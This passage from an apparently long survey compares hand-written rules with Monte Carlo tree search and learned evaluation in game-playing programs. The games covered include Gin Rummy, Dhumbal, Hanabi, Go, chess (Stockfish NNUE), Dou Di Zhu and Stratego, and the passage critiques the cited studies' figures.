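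Godlewski (2022), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, his doctoral thesis on the same game, looked at pruning separately. He gave one decision at a time to MCTS and made the other two at random, again with a budget of 40. At a slightly different hard level, on which a completely random player won about 4.5% of games, the results were:

| Decision made by MCTS | Wins without pruning | Wins with pruning |
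|---|---|---|
| Planning | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Questing | 7.0% | 21.8% |
| Defence | 15.9% | 21.0% |

The questing rule, a single line of arithmetic, tripled the win rate. It keeps only groups whose willpower exceeds the current threat by more than 2. Suppose the threat is 2 and two characters with willpower 4 and 1 are available. As printed in the code, the rule rejects either character alone and keeps the pair, whose total is 5. The margin makes sense because the next card usually adds 2 or 3 to the threat.

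The planning rule was much less useful. If the player could afford Gandalf, it left only two options: buying him or buying nothing. Even with this rule, the search planned no better than random choice. Adding it to a player that already used MCTS for questing and defence lowered the win rate from 32.7% to 24.3%. Godlewski suggests that planning needs more elaborate rules, because the player's budget changes unpredictably from round to round.

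More search helped a great deal at this level. With MCTS used for questing and defence, and planning done at random, the win rate rose to 73.6% with a budget of 200 playouts and 82.8% with 800. The earlier conclusion that more than 40 playouts were unnecessary was based on the medium level, where results had stopped improving. The best settings used about a tenth of the budget on each new position, so the program evaluated only around ten positions per decision, but each fairly reliably.

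### A Spades partner that seemed weak

Spades is a trick-taking card game for two partnerships, in which players bid how many tricks they expect to win. *Integrating Monte Carlo Tree Search with Knowledge-Based Methods to Create Engaging Play* (Whitehouse et al., 2013) describes a search player for a commercial mobile version with more than 2.5 million downloads. The publisher, AI Factory, already had a program it had tuned over many years.

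AI Factory (2013) reports that ISMCTS without any added knowledge won 64% of its games against the company's older Spades program. Rollason explains in *Tuning Spades* that the older program combined a hand-written evaluation with Monte Carlo search, so the match compared search without rules to a mixture of rules and search. ISMCTS took days to develop, compared with many months for the older program, and ran 2,500 iterations in less than a quarter of a second on an ordinary phone.

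AI Factory's testers thought the new version was weaker than the old one. If every playout gives the same result, the search picks a card at random, so a computer partner might waste a trump on a trick that its own side has already won. This may not affect the outcome, but it looks like a blunder, and players notice it especially when a partner does it.

The developers then added rules, many of them from the old program, that gave the search an initial preference for some moves but left the final choice to the playouts. The first set seemed to make the player one or two percentage points weaker, if it had any effect, but people thought it played better. Later refinements also made it measurably stronger than the plain search.

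Other parts of the game use rules too. AI Factory's *Figuring out the Opponent's hand in Spades* describes a hand-written system that works out which cards each player is likely to hold, so that the search can deal more plausible hands before its playouts. AI Factory kept written rules for bidding because MCTS was poor at it. For choosing cards, it found it easier to write rules for which moves to avoid than for which move to play, since the search could choose among the rest.

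## Games in which the hand-written player won

In most of the matches so far, search did at least as well as hand-written rules once it had enough playouts and some rules of its own. In Gin Rummy, Dhumbal and Hanabi, however, simple rules beat a search that looked further ahead, for different reasons.

### Gin Rummy: why early knocking wins

In Gin Rummy, two players hold ten cards each and try to arrange them into runs (three or more consecutive cards of one suit) and sets (three or four cards of one rank). Cards that fit into neither are *deadwood*. Picture cards count 10 points, aces 1, and other cards their face value. On each turn, a player draws from the stock or takes the top discard, then discards one card face up. A player with at most 10 points of deadwood can *knock* to end the hand and score the difference between the two players' deadwood. If the opponent's deadwood is equal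 or lower, the opponent scores instead. A player with no deadwood can declare *gin* for a bonus.

Kelidari and colleagues wrote the expert in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* as a fixed opponent for measuring learned players. Besides working out the best arrangement of its hand exactly, it follows three rules:

- take the top discard only if it lowers the deadwood;
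- discard the card that leaves the least deadwood, or the highest card if there is a tie;
- knock as soon as possible, and declare gin only if that takes no extra turn.

The second rule resembles a one-ply search with deadwood as the evaluation function. But the program never simulates a later draw or the opponent's turn, and it does not try to guess the opponent's cards.

The hand-written expert won 99.5% of its games against random play and 70.2% against an earlier champion that learned by playing against itself. Kelidari and colleagues state that the expert beat every player they trained 70% to 99% of the time. But their strongest player won 34.2% of 2,000 games against the expert, so the lower figure should be about 66%.

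Early knocking was an assumption in the expert's design, and the expert's success doesn't prove that assumption right. Kelidari and colleagues tested it by changing only that rule, so that the program waited for gin. The changed program got gin in 96% of its games against random play, but its win rate against the learned champion fell from 70% to 15%.

The rules of the game explain much of this. A player with three combinations of three cards can always knock, because the tenth card counts at most 10 points. To declare gin, the player must also fit the tenth card into a combination, and each turn of waiting gives the opponent another chance to knock. The learned players also declared gin in less than 1% of their games against the expert, even when their training rewarded gin three times as much as a knock.

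The scoring also favours knocking, because any positive score counts as one win and the bonus for gin has no value. In a match for points, waiting for gin would sometimes be worthwhile, although a player that wins only 15% of its hands would need very large bonuses to catch up.

### What held the Gin Rummy search back

Kelidari and colleagues also matched ISMCTS against the expert. ISMCTS won 10% of its games with 10 playouts per move, 17% with 30, 21% with 60 and 26% with 120. An oracle search, which started from the true position, won 41% with 10 playouts and 85% with 120. Search can therefore beat these rules, at least when it has information that a fair player lacks.

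The fair search ran very few playouts. After drawing, a player can discard any of 11 cards, so 120 playouts allow about 11 per card. A win rate based on 11 playouts has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, far too large to separate similar discards. The Scopone search ran 4,000 playouts per move and the Magic search 10,000. The Gin Rummy search was still improving at 120, the largest number tested in the study. It took one to two seconds to run 60 playouts, so 4,000 would have taken one to two minutes per move.

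Many of these playouts also started from unrealistic hands. Before each one, the search dealt the unseen cards uniformly at random, ignoring what the opponent's moves had revealed. For example, if the opponent picks up the 8 of hearts, the card probably completes a run or set, so discarding the 7 or 9 of hearts or another 8 becomes risky. Playouts that start from uniformly random hands largely fail to reflect this risk.

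Uniform dealing also gives the simulated opponent an average hand at every stage of the game. Ten random cards are worth about 65 points before subtracting any combinations. A real opponent has spent several turns getting rid of high cards and may be about to knock. The simulated opponent is usually much further from knocking, so the search overestimates how many turns remain.

GIB reduced this type of error in bridge by giving more weight to deals that fitted the earlier plays. Kelidari and colleagues tested neither this weighting nor a search that used the expert's rules in its playouts. By the policy improvement argument, such a search should at least match the expert if its estimates are accurate enough.

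The paper attributes the fair search's weakness to strategy fusion, saying that the search solves each guessed deal separately. But it also describes the search as using an information-set tree, which is meant to prevent that. The difference between 26% and 85% therefore doesn't isolate the effect of strategy fusion or of the opponent's hidden hand. If the true position included the order of the stock, the oracle also knew which cards both players would draw.

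Seeing the opponent's hand did not help a learned player, which won 24.7% of its games against the expert with those cards as an extra input and 25.5% without them. The expert doesn't use this information, so a player can reach the expert's level without it. The Gin Rummy result is good evidence that a few well-chosen rules can beat a small search, but weak evidence about what a larger or better-informed search could do.

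### Dhumbal: a large win over weak opponents

Dhumbal is a card game for two to five players, popular in Nepal. Everyone starts with five cards and tries to reduce the total value of their hand, where an ace counts 1 and a king 13. On each turn, a player discards a single card, several cards of the same rank, or a run of at least three in one suit, then draws one card. A player who starts a turn with 10 points or fewer can instead end the round by declaring *jhyap*. The declarer wins if everyone else has more points, and otherwise receives a penalty.

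Malla wrote four rule-based players for *AI Agents for the Dhumbal Card Game*. The most successful, Aggressive, declares as soon as it can. It picks up a discard if the card is worth at most 4 points or completes a combination. It chooses its own discards with a formula:

score = 1.2 × (v + 2n + 10v/V + 3 for a run + 50 if at most 10 points remain)

Here v is the value of the discarded cards, n is their number, and V is the value of the whole hand. For a hand of two kings, a 9, a 4 and a 2, discarding both kings scores 43.6, discarding one king scores 21.8, and discarding the 9 scores 15.8. The factor of 1.2, meant to represent a willingness to take risks, has no effect on the choice because it multiplies every score. In practice, the player discards as many points as it can.

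Aggressive then played 1,024 four-player rounds against ISMCTS, a random player and a neural network trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common learning method that changes a policy in small steps:

| Player | Rounds won | Coins per round | Successful declarations | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive rules | 88.3% | +70.1 | 92.6% | 0.01 ms |
| ISMCTS | 9.0% | −12.8 | 100% | 1,451 ms |
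| PPO | 1.5% | −29.2 | 87.5% | 2.4 ms |
| Random | 1.3% | −28.0 | 81.8% | 0.01 ms |

Aggressive won 88.3% of its 1,024 rounds in the championship. An equal share would be 25%, and the difference is too large to be luck. But against the other three rule-based players, Aggressive won only 35.1% of rounds, while they won 25.1%, 20.4% and 19.4%. Its championship result was therefore mostly due to weak opponents.

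A dominant player also leaves few rounds for the others to win. ISMCTS won about three quarters of the rounds that Aggressive didn't, so it was clearly better than random play. PPO was not measurably better than random play.

Malla concludes that Dhumbal rewards aggressive play more than complex modelling of the hidden cards. The matches between rule-based players provide some evidence for this. The Conservative player waited until it had 7 points or fewer and succeeded with 93.7% of its declarations, but won only 19.4% of the rounds. The Aggressive player succeeded with 76.2% and won far more rounds, so waiting evidently hurts a player more than an occasional failed declaration.

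The perfect success rate of ISMCTS may therefore be a weakness. Malla sees it as a sign that the search modelled the opponents' hands well, but the search won only about 92 rounds. Either it rarely got down to 10 points before the round ended, or it waited too long to declare. The published figures don't show which.

Several features of the search may explain its poor play. Its playouts used random legal moves, so the simulated players did not try to lower their hands. A good discard would then make little difference to the simulated result, and the simulated opponents would take longer to finish than Aggressive did. The search also used only three guessed deals per iteration. Malla reports the time per decision but not the number of playouts, so it is hard to tell whether the search ran enough.

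The formula for choosing moves in the tree may also have been badly scaled. It adds an exploration bonus to a move's average result in coins. After 100 visits to a position and five to a move, the bonus is at most 1.4 coins, while Aggressive gained 70 per round. Unless the code rescales the coins, one unlucky playout could make the search neglect a good move for a long time.

Malla chose ISMCTS for the championship after it beat ordinary MCTS in 542 of 1,024 two-player rounds (52.9%). The uncertainty is about three percentage points, so the two may be equally strong. The paper reports a significant difference, but its test wrongly treats the two players' results as independent, when every win for one is a loss for the other.

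PPO trained for 10,000 rounds in five-player games, and its win rate during training levelled off at 9% to 10%, about half the equal share of 20%. The reward system added a point for every valid discard or draw, so the network could earn reward by prolonging a round as well as by winning it. PPO beat another learned player before the championship, but that doesn't show that either had learned to play well.

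The comparison shows that Aggressive is a good set of rules, but it doesn't show that rules suit Dhumbal better than search does. Malla has published the code, so other researchers could test that second claim by replacing the random playouts with Aggressive's rules, increasing the search budget and changing the exploration bonus.

### Hanabi: hints that carry more than they say

In Hanabi, the players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. They score a point for each card they place, up to 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint by pointing out all the cards of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and a discard brings one back. The game ends early after three misplayed cards.

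A hint can convey more than its literal meaning if the partners have agreed on a *convention*. Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents*, describe a player who holds a red 1 and a blue 1 after the team has played a red 1. Pointing out both 1s would not show which is useful. But if the team hints only at playable cards, a player whose single blue card is pointed out knows to play it without knowing its rank.

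Competitive human players learn such conventions from a system that their community publishes and teaches, according to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026). Programs can use codes that are harder for people to follow, and the most successful of these codes come from puzzles in which people guess the colour of their own hats.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara have agreed on a public rule that assigns every hand a number from 0 to 3:

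- 0: play the first card;
- 1: play the second card;
- 2: play the third card;
- 3: discard the first card.

They also number the hints Ann can give. A colour hint to Bob means 0, a rank hint to Bob means 1, a colour hint to Cara means 2, and a rank hint to Cara means 3.

Ann sees that Bob's hand has the number 1 and Cara's has the number 3. The sum is 4, which leaves 0 after division by 4, so she gives Bob a colour hint. Bob sees Cara's hand and works out that her number is 3, so his own must be 1 for the sum to leave 0. He plays his second card. Cara sees that Bob's number is 1 and concludes that hers is 3, so she discards her first card. Both partners learn what to do from one hint, whichever colour Ann names.

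Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2018) report in *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition* that a five-player program by Cox and colleagues used this idea to score 24.68 points on average. It doesn't need to search through future moves, but every partner has to know the code. Goodman notes that a later version by Bouzy worked with other numbers of players but had to drop the rule against hints that point to no cards.

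### Why plain search missed the value of a hint

Walton-Rivers and colleagues compared search and rule-based players without such a code. Each player joined teams in which all the other members were copies of one program. They used seven different partner programs, including one that moved at random and one with deliberate flaws, so the scores were low. The search players had one second per move, and each player took part in 11,200 games:

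| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Piers (rules) | 11.18 |
| Flat Monte Carlo with the IGGI rules | 10.97 |
| IGGI (rules) | 10.96 |
| ISMCTS with a model of its partners | 10.74 |
| ISMCTS | 5.90 |
| Random | 4.59 |

Piers has nine rules. It plays a card that is certain to fit. If it has more than one life left, it will also play a card that is at least 60% likely to fit. Otherwise it usually gives a hint about a useful card. If hints are running low, it points out a card that a partner can safely discard.

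Ordinary ISMCTS scored barely more than random play. Its simulated partners did not respond to hints as the real ones would, so spending a token on a hint appeared to achieve little. The search also spent much of its time on moves the partners would never make. Earlier work had found a smaller disadvantage. According to Goodman, MCTS with 500 iterations scored 14.5, compared with 15.4 for a simple rule-based player.

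Walton-Rivers and colleagues improved the search by giving it a copy of each partner's rules, which it used to predict that partner's moves. This nearly doubled its average score. In games with three, four or five players, the search beat every rule-based player in the test, although those players lacked this information about their partners. In two-player games it scored only 8.36, while the rule-based player Piers scored 11.91. The search still chose its own simulated moves at random, and these make up half of all moves in a two-player game.

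Flat Monte Carlo with the IGGI rules did no better than the rules themselves. This doesn't contradict the policy improvement argument, because the search assumed that its partners also followed IGGI, and most of them didn't.

### Letting a program order the rules

The order of the rules matters in Hanabi as it does in Scopone and Magic. Canaan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find a good one. They started with 200 random orderings of about 50 rules, played games with each, then combined and changed the best ones over 500 generations. They did this separately for teams of identical players and for the mixed partners that Walton-Rivers and colleagues had used:

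| Version | Identical partners | Mixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier rules | 18.16 | 11.18 |
| Evolved order | 18.38 | 11.45 |
| With new rules | 19.07 | 11.50 |
| Separate order for two-player games | 19.32 | 11.65 |

Under one new rule, a player plays a card that a partner has just pointed out if it is likely enough to fit. Under another, the player tries to choose hints that won't mislead the partner. Together the two rules work as a simple convention. A version of the first rule came first in 24 of the 30 best rule lists for identical partners, but in only 13 of the 30 for mixed partners. Some of the mixed partners gave hints at random, so there was less reason to trust their hints.

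The gain with mixed partners is small. When Canaan and colleagues tested their own copy of Piers, it scored 11.28 instead of 11.18, so the evolved player's advantage may be less than 0.4 points. Some of the evolved lists also contained useless rules. One began with a rule to play cards that were at least 80% likely to fit, which was unnecessary because the next rule was the same with a limit of 60%.

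A search using Bouzy's rules had already scored 20.22 with identical partners, but it took about 10 seconds per move. The competition that Canaan and colleagues were preparing for allowed only 40 milliseconds, which favoured a list of rules.

### Search that respects the agreement

*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to add search without breaking the partners' conventions. All players first agree on a policy, which can be hand-written or learned. In the simplest version, only one player searches and the others follow the policy exactly.

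The searching player keeps a list of the hands it could hold and removes those that don't fit its partners' moves. For example, if the policy would make a partner point out a playable card but the partner discards instead, the searching player can remove every hand for which the policy would have required a hint. It tries each legal move on a sample of the remaining hands, has everyone follow the policy until the end of the game, and chooses the move with the best average score. If that move improves on the policy's move by no more than 0.05 points, it keeps to the policy.

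The table gives the average score without search, followed by the score when one player searches:

| Agreed policy | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot, with human-style conventions | 22.99 → 24.21 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| WTFWThat, with a hat code | 19.45 → 22.78 | 24.20 → 24.83 | 24.83 → 24.96 | 24.89 → 24.94 |
| SAD, a learned player | 24.08 → 24.53 | 23.99 → 24.61 | 23.81 → 24.49 | 23.01 → 23.91 |

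Without search, the hand-written hat code beat the learned player in games with three or more players. It did badly in two-player games, where only one partner can receive an instruction. Search improved every policy, but it could add little to a player that already scored 24.89 out of 25. The share of perfect five-player games still rose from 91.5% to 95.5%.

Two-player teams did worse when both players searched independently than when only one did. Each player assumed that the other was following SmartBot's rules, so a move chosen by search could lead the partner to rule out the hand it actually held. Lerer and colleagues therefore had to allow for some doubt about the partner's policy. With 5% doubt and no minimum gain for departing from the rules, the team scored only 14.41. Requiring a gain of at least 0.2 points raised the score to 24.18, still slightly below the 24.21 with only one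 searching player.

In a more elaborate version, both players search, and each reproduces the other's calculations, including the random numbers. Neither knows which hand the other sees, so they have to repeat the search for every possible hand. There can be nearly 10 million possibilities at the start of a game, so they wait until further moves have reduced the number. Searching this way raised SmartBot's score to as much as 24.48, but at that setting a game took about 90 hours of processor-core time, compared with two hours when only one player searched.

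Lerer and colleagues proved that, when the other players' policies are known, search can lower the average score by no more than

2 × T × Δ × A / √N

where T is the maximum number of turns, Δ is the range of scores, A is the number of actions and N is the number of playouts per move. This is a form of the policy improvement argument that allows for sampling error. Grooten, Poot and colleagues (2022), in *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?*, proved that a Hanabi game can last at most 89 turns. With 25 points and 20 possible actions in a two-player game, the formula guarantees a loss of less than one point only with about 8 billion playouts per move. The measured improvements are therefore much better evidence for the method than the guarantee.

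### Good partners and unfamiliar ones

According to Grooten and colleagues, the best Hanabi scores for three to five players as of 2022 came from the hat code with search. With two players, a learned policy with a newer search method had the best score, 24.62. Its 0.01-point lead over the best score of Lerer and colleagues is smaller than the uncertainty. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) explains that the newer method can look more than one ply ahead when both players search.

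These scores all come from teams that had agreed on a policy in advance. Two earlier learned players averaged about 18 and 20 points with copies of themselves but nearly zero with other partners. *The Convention Gap* (2026) notes that programs trained by playing with themselves often develop conventions that fail with independently trained partners. A hat code has the same weakness, since a partner who doesn't know it will take each hint literally. Rules based on human play can be easier to share. Canaan and colleagues report that a player using such rules, built by Eger and colleagues, scored 17.1 with a copy of itself and 14.99 with people.

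*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) introduced programs trained on more than 100,000 recorded games to imitate human players, so that cooperation with people could be tested more systematically. A player can score highly with these partners only if it can work with the way people use hints. A nearly perfect score in a team of identical programs doesn't show this ability.

Language models are a newer alternative that can play without training specifically for Hanabi. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best averaged 15 to 18 points, below both the strongest search players and experienced people. Each result for a given number of players came from only 10 games, and newer models may do better. The scoring was also more generous, since a team kept its points after losing all its lives,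 while Lerer and colleagues scored such a game as zero.

When different language models played together, the team's score fell between the scores that the weaker and stronger models each got when playing with copies of themselves. This makes the language models more adaptable than many specialised learned players, although they scored lower.

### Strategy games and NetHack

Rules have also done well against search in games with many possible actions per turn. *The Design of "Stratega"* (Perez-Liebana, Hurtado Grueso and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for creating strategy games in which players command groups of units. In early experiments, MCTS and a search that evolves sequences of actions performed poorly compared with simple sample rules, but the paper gives no scores. Five units with ten options each allow 100,000 combinations per turn, so a small search can examine only a fraction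 of them. The 2021 NetHack Challenge used a single-player computer game about exploring randomly generated dungeons. A hand-written program called AutoAscend won and clearly outscored the best learned player, although no program finished the game. That contest mainly compared rules with learning, not with search, and it is too old to show how current learned players would do.

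## Learned knowledge in place of hand-written knowledge

In the 1990s, TD-Gammon and Logistello learned to evaluate positions by playing against themselves. In 2017, DeepMind did the same for Go with AlphaGo Zero and then for chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with AlphaZero. Both DeepMind programs learn an evaluation function and a policy together and use them to guide Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS).

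### One training cycle

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. According to Plaat, experts at the time had thought such a result was at least ten years away. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started from random play, given only the rules, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

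Its knowledge is in a neural network, which is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a value v between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). One cycle of training works like this:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of an MCTS. There are no playouts. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the search passes that value back up the path.
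2. The program converts the number of times it tried each move into probabilities and picks its move with them.
3. When the game ends, the program labels every position in it with the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
4. A training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the network's move probabilities get closer to those of the search, and its values get closer to the results.
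5. The new network guides the search in the next games.

Inside the tree, the search picks the move with the highest score, as in ordinary MCTS, but the bonus now depends on the network's opinion of the move:

score = Q + K × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value found after the move, P is the probability that the network gave it, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for the position. Suppose K is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations:

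| Move | P | n | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 60 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.3 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.2 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The network gave A the highest probability, but the positions after B have turned out better, so the search runs the next simulation on B, and probably most of the later ones. If the final simulation counts are 320, 1,120 and 160, the search probabilities are 20%, 70% and 10%. The network will learn to give those probabilities in similar positions instead of 50%, 30% and 20%.

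Training does this by reducing an error, or *loss*:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p + c × (sum of the squared parameters)

The middle term is a sum over the moves, where π is the search's probability for each move and p is the network's. If the network gave this position a value of 0.1 and the player won, the first term is 0.81. The second term is 1.14, and it would fall to 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. The last term discourages extreme parameters, which often fit the training games but not new ones.

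The search is the policy improvement step, since it usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training then stores that improvement in the network, so the next search starts from a better policy. The policy improvement theorem doesn't guarantee progress here, because the network's values are only estimates. AlphaGo Zero therefore adopted a new network only after it won 55% of its games against the best network so far. AlphaZero drops this check and updates one network continually. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), AlphaZero's training data come from a queue in which new and slightly better games replace old ones.

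After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network remained better at predicting expert moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

### The same network with and without search

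A larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. Silver and colleagues then rated it against its predecessors at five seconds per move, and included a player that simply took the network's most probable move:

| Player | Searches during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network only | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion, 2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, 2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
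| AlphaGo Master (also used human games) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5,185 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. By the Elo formula, its network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the complete program. But the network alone was still nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which searched using 176 graphics processors.

These figures don't show how much of the program's strength comes from search and how much from learning. The search is strong because the network evaluates positions well, and the network learned to do so from millions of games played with search. Even with search switched off during play, the network still benefits from the search used in training.

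AlphaZero's chess match against Stockfish shows the extent to which better judgement can replace search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the other 72, a score of 64%. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips and Stockfish on 64 processor threads, so the match is weak evidence of which used its computing power better. A longer match that DeepMind published in 2018 was closer, with AlphaZero winning 155 games, losing 6 and drawing 839.

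For a smaller program of the same type, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports ratings at several search limits. The network alone reached 1,658 Elo, and 100,000 searches per move raised this to 3,251. The last tenfold increase, from 10,000 to 100,000 searches, added only 137 points. A much smaller network, trained to imitate the full one, reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches, 241 points less than the full network with 10,000. In this range, using the better network raised the rating more than searching ten times as much, though each search with the small network also takes less computation.

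Other researchers have tried to get strong chess from a network without a search tree. DeepMind's best-known attempt, a 2024 network with 270 million parameters, learned from positions scored by Stockfish. It rates each legal move and plays the best, so it looks at most one ply ahead. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. However, *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that the same player was rated only 2,299 in a tournament among chess programs. An Elo rating describes results within one group of opponents, and people probably exploit a network's occasional tactical blunders less reliably than programs do.

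*CHSM8* (2026) reports ratings for this family of networks from games against Stockfish. The version with 270 million parameters scored 2,505, lower than the 2,584 of a version with 136 million. The same tests include ChessLFM, a weaker network whose own search raised its rating by about 310 points, to 2,001, and its time per move from 24 to 759 milliseconds. With search, ChessLFM was rated about 100 points above two CHSM8 networks that don't search, but it lost to both in direct play. This is another case in which ratings from games against a third player would have led to the wrong prediction.

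The strongest networks that play without search now come from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one of them, BT4, as grandmaster-level on its policy alone. The paper mentions a match with five wins against a person rated above 2,100, but this can't establish grandmaster strength because grandmasters are usually rated 2,500 or more. BT4 uses the design from *Chessformer* (2026), which *Beyond Search-Imitation* describes as the strongest for play without search.

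The BT4 network learned from games played with search, and *Beyond Search-Imitation* argues that this prepares it poorly for playing without search. A network on its own makes mistakes that the complete program would avoid, so it reaches positions that rarely occur in its training games. The paper proposes further self-play in which the network plays without search and learns from the results.

### Stockfish replaces its formula

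Stockfish's developers kept their alpha-beta search and changed only the evaluation. The Stockfish that AlphaZero played in 2017 used a much longer version of Shannon's formula. The formula added up weighted terms for material, mobility, trapped pieces, pawn structure, king safety and other features, and experts had refined it over many years.

A network as large as AlphaZero's would make an alpha-beta search far too slow. In August 2020 Stockfish adopted NNUE, an "efficiently updatable" neural network that programmers had first developed for shogi. It is small, and because a move changes only a few of its inputs, the program can update part of the calculation instead of repeating all of it. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* gives the results of two matches between the new evaluation and the old one:

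| Time for each side | Threads | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s + 0.1 s per move | 1 | 60,000 | 40.3% | 45.4% | 14.2% | 93 ± 2 |
| 20 s + 0.2 s per move | 8 | 40,000 | 31.9% | 61.4% | 6.7% | 89 ± 2 |

Few experiments compare learned and hand-written knowledge so directly. Both sides used the same search and had the same time, so the gain of about 90 points accounts for the time spent running the network. The Phoenix experiments in the 1980s fixed the search depth instead, so they did not account for the time each kind of knowledge took to compute.

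The network learned to predict the scores that Stockfish's searches gave to millions of positions. At first those searches still used the old formula, so part of what the network learned was the formula's knowledge, combined with what a search of moderate depth adds to it.

For the next three years Stockfish kept the formula for positions in which one side was so far ahead that a fast, rough answer was good enough. The developers removed it in July 2023. According to Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, removing it made the program about 2 points weaker in three tests of 100,000 games each, and they accepted the loss because the formula took up roughly a quarter of the code. Stockfish's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, puts the formula about 250 points behind the network. The first release without it, Stockfish 16.1, had a second, smaller network for the lopsided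 positions, which Stockfish 19 has also dropped.

Human knowledge of chess has returned in the choice of inputs for neural networks. The network in Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, receives extra inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and the network in Stockfish 19, released later that year, receives inputs for pairs of pawns. Programmers choose these inputs because they know that threats and pawn formations matter, but training determines how much each is worth. Each release gained up to about 45 points over the one before, though the developers made other changes too. Stockfish, the leading alpha-beta program, is now trained on scores from the networks of Leela, which uses MCTS.

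Stockfish is still the strongest chess program overall. An April 2026 rating list, cited in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), puts it at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444. Stockfish also won the Top Chess Engine Championship that ended that month, its twelfth consecutive title, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. In the final it beat Reckless, a newcomer that also combines alpha-beta search with a learned evaluation, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses. Leela, the usual finalist, had come third in the qualifying division. But *Chessformer* reports several elite tournaments in which Leela finished ahead of fields that included Stockfish.

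### Dou Di Zhu and Stratego

In chess and Go, players can see the whole position, which suits a search guided by a neural network. In games with hidden information, some of the strongest learned players have not used search.

DouZero, which Daochen Zha and colleagues presented in 2021, plays Dou Di Zhu, a card game in which a landlord plays against two others. The game has 27,472 different moves, counting every combination of cards a player may put down, which makes tree search awkward. DouZero's training is more like that of MENACE, the matchbox player, than AlphaZero's. The program plays complete games against itself and trains a network to predict the final result from the situation and the move. It then plays the move with the best prediction and does not search during training or play.

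Zha and colleagues tested DouZero on 10,000 deals, each played twice with the roles exchanged. It won about 76% of its games against RHCP, a hand-written program that divides its hand into good combinations, and about 59% against DeltaDou, a learned player that searches using guesses at the hidden cards. DouZero had trained for days on one server with four graphics processors. Learning doesn't always work so well in card games. The best learned player in the Gin Rummy study lost about two thirds of its games to simple expert rules.

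Stratego has even more hidden information. Each player sets up 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see, and tries to capture the other's flag. Players learn the ranks of two pieces only when one attacks the other. The two sides can set up in about 10⁶⁶ ways, so a program can examine only a minute fraction of them.

DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) learned to play Stratego by self-play and does not search. The game requires bluffing, and a player that always trains against its latest self can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. The training method therefore penalises the policy for moving too far from a reference policy. Once the policy stabilises, it becomes the new reference and the process repeats, which moves the successive policies towards a Nash equilibrium. During play, the program filters out very improbable moves and corrects some remaining errors, so the network doesn't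 decide everything.

DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing programs, some of them former computer champions. On the online platform Gravon, it won 42 of 50 ranked games against expert human players. That is a strong result, but it doesn't show that DeepNash could beat the very best players.

Ataraxos, a Stratego program introduced in 2025 by Samuel Sokota and colleagues, combines self-play training with search during play. Before each move, it uses a learned model to guess what the opponent's hidden pieces probably are, simulates continuations from those guesses, and adjusts its policy for the current position. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, one of the most successful Stratego players ever, it won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Its training cost a few thousand dollars, far less than that of DeepMind's earlier Stratego program. The two programs also differ in how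 they were trained, so comparing them doesn't show how much the search added.

### From search to learning in one competition

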